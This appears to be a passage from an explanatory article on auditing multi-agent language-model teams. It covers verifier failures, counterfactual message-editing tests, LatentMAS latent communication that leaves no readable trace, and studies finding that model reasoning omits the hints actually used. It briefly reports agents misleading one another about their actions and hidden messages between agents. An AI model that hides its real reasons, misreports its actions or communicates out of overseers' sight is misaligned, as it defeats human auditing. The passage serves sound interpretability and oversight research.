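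The verifier also missed errors that it was there to catch. It had accepted 16 of the 42 properly falsified rationales in an audit. A person who didn't know its verdict rejected nine of ten such rationales or marked them unclear. A role called "verifier" or "critic" is therefore weak evidence that any criticism took place. Of 100 unaltered rationales, 11 misstated the evidence, so errors also occur when no experimenter plants them.

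Deleting a message is a cruder test than replacing it. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) points out that removing an agent changes what every later agent receives, so the comparison measures the value of the agent's presence, not of the particular message it wrote. If the village hall's investigator deletes the whole task list, the engineer may fail simply because it has no instructions. Changing a single line, as she did when she restored the missing rule, avoids this problem.

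She can test the planner's stated reason in a similar way. She stops the planner just before it writes the task list, changes its sentence about the database to "the database will not prevent double bookings", and lets it continue. If the rule appears much more often over repeated runs, the sentence had an effect. If nothing changes, the stated reason probably wasn't the real one. As a control, she can reword the sentence without changing its meaning, because any edit might disturb the result.

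### Can readers predict what an agent will do?

A good explanation should help a person predict behaviour in a new case. An experimenter could test this by showing readers the planner's role and its trace up to the task list, then asking whether the list would include the double-booking rule if the specification mentioned it on the first page instead of the second. The experimenter could then run the planner on both versions to check the readers' predictions.

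One group of readers should get the role and the trace, a second only the trace, and a third neither. The third group shows how often readers are right by guessing. The value of the role is how much more often the first group is right than the second. The experimenter could then repeat the test with a single agent's trace for the same job.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) evaluates explanations of single models in experiments that change the models' inputs. It describes cases in which a model's reasoning contained no false claim about the cause of its action but gave no basis for predicting that action. A check for false statements could miss this problem.

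Nobody appears to have run this kind of test with readers of a team's trace. Narrow roles could plausibly make agents easier to predict, particularly when permissions enforce the role, but that experiment is still needed to check. The measurements of role drift suggest that a role prompt alone would help readers less than its wording implies.

### Agents that exchange internal states

Some teams give up readable messages to save time and tokens. When a model writes, it reduces each hidden state, the long list of numbers in its last layer, to a single token. Much of what the numbers could express disappears at that point. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced LatentMAS, a method that avoids this step between agents. In a sequence of planner, critic, refiner and solver, it works as follows:

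1. The planner reads the question and its role instructions. Instead of writing a token, it feeds its last hidden state back into the network as the next input, after an adjustment that makes the numbers resemble ordinary input. It repeats this for a set number of steps, for example 40.
2. The software copies the planner's key-value cache. This cache holds intermediate results from every layer, which a model normally stores so that it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token. It covers both the text the planner read and the steps it took without words.
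3. The critic starts with this cache in front of its own, as though it had already processed the same material.
4. The remaining agents continue in the same way, and only the solver writes text.

The table compares three arrangements that all use Qwen3-14B, an open model. The token counts cover output only.

| Test | Single model | Team with text | LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 83.7%, 1,118 tokens | 93.8%, 3,324 tokens | 95.2%, 644 tokens |
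| Medical questions (MedQA) | 64.7%, 1,746 tokens | 80.3%, 3,444 tokens | 80.7%, 1,841 tokens |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | 76.8%, 2,366 tokens | 81.1%, 5,934 tokens | 86.5%, 2,042 tokens |

Zou and colleagues report that, across all their tests, LatentMAS used 70.8% to 83.7% fewer output tokens than teams that exchange text, and ran about four times as fast. The gain in average accuracy was smaller, at 2.8% to 4.6%.

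However, the planner, the critic and the refiner leave no text behind. If the final program allows double bookings, an investigator can see that the critic ran but not whether it flagged the problem. She also can't compare the planner's message with the specification, and being able to do so was the main advantage of a team's trace. Zou and colleagues added a "debug mode" that converts the internal steps into text. This should help, but the text would need the same tests as any other explanation, because it could read well and still omit information the next agent used.

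There is also some doubt about how much the agents tell one another. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, replaced the internal message that reached the final agent with one that the same senders had produced for a different problem. They could then divide the effect of communication into two parts. If $U$ is accuracy with a given message, then

$$U_{\text{right}} - U_{\text{none}} = (U_{\text{other}} - U_{\text{none}}) + (U_{\text{right}} - U_{\text{other}})$$

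The first bracket is the effect of receiving a message about the wrong problem. The second is the added effect of content about the right problem. Results are in percentage points. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems.

| Model and test | Whole effect | Message about another problem | Added by the right content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MATH-500 | +15.0 | +8.3 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | +10.0 | +8.1 | +1.9 |
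| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | −1.0 | −6.2 | +5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | +1.7 | +4.0 | −2.3 |

On MATH-500, the smaller model kept more than half of its gain when the message was about a different problem, and the larger model kept about four fifths. A perfect translation of the message into English would therefore explain only part of the improvement. Each row covers only 40 to 100 problems, so the 1.9 points could easily be chance. The results in the last two rows go in opposite directions for the two models, so the share of the gain that depends on the message's content would have to be measured again for any other team.

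The audit also shows that message-change tests don't require readable messages. *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a particularly clear version. One agent needs a code from a table that only the other agent can see, and the two exchange internal states. The experimenters change one entry in the table and check whether the first agent's answer changes to match. Such a test can establish that a fact passed from one agent to the other, even though no person could have read the message.

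### What one model's reasoning can show

A single agent that writes out its reasoning may leave a fuller record than a team that exchanges short task lists. Its written doubts about the calendar appear in the same trace as the specification, tool results and final code, so an investigator doesn't have to work out what information each agent had received. However, the written reasoning may not show what produced the result.

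A model's written reasoning often leaves out something important. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites an experiment in which models mentioned a hint in fewer than 20% of the cases where they had used it. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes models that changed their answers when experimenters reordered the options in a multiple-choice question, then gave logical-sounding reasons that didn't mention the order. It also reports "silent error corrections", in which a model makes a mistake in its written steps, leaves the mistake there, and continues as if it had fixed it.

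It is hard to say how often agents act against their stated reasoning, because the estimate depends on the method of measurement. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) compares the decisions that agents state in their reasoning with what they then do. The measured rate of mismatch varied about tenfold between two ways of identifying the stated decision: searching for the last matching phrase in the text, and requiring the agent to mark its decision with a tag. The paper warns only against such simple text searches and doesn't dispute that unfaithful reasoning exists. Developers who want to check an agent's reasons against its actions should require it to state its decision in a fixed format.

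Tests with hints also work on teams, but the experimenter has to test each agent's reasoning separately and follow the hint from one agent to the next. For example, a misleading comment in an old file might lead the planner to drop the double-booking rule. The engineer then writes, accurately, that it followed the task list. It can't mention the comment because it never saw it. If the planner's reasoning doesn't mention the comment either, the engineer's explanation, though faithful, lets the investigator trace the error only as far as the task list.

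Agents can also mislead one another about what they have done, as Anthropic's conflict experiment shows. An investigator should therefore check an agent's report against the software's record of its tool calls, if there is one.

Researchers with access to a network can alter its internal states as well as read its text. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) does this with pairs of agents playing the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. The researchers built steering vectors, like those in Mixture of Roles, from the difference between the internal states that went with messages about mutual benefit and those that went with selfish messages. They tested the vectors at each of the network's 28 layers and let the game continue to follow the effect through the agents' later exchanges.

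Internal analysis can therefore extend to teams, at least in a simple game between open models. It is easier with one model, because researchers have only one network and one context to examine. For a team of copies of the same model, they can use one set of tools but have to apply it in each agent's context. They have to analyse each network separately if the team mixes models. Customers of an online service usually lack the access needed for any of this analysis.

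Access to a model's internal states doesn't guarantee an explanation of its output either. *Would this change your answer?* reports a null result for interpretability tools, which try to explain a model from those states, including on data from reasoning models. For most developers, the practical method is to change an input or a message and rerun the agent. A team has more places to make the change, but each extra agent adds variation between runs, so the developer may need more repetitions to see a clear effect.
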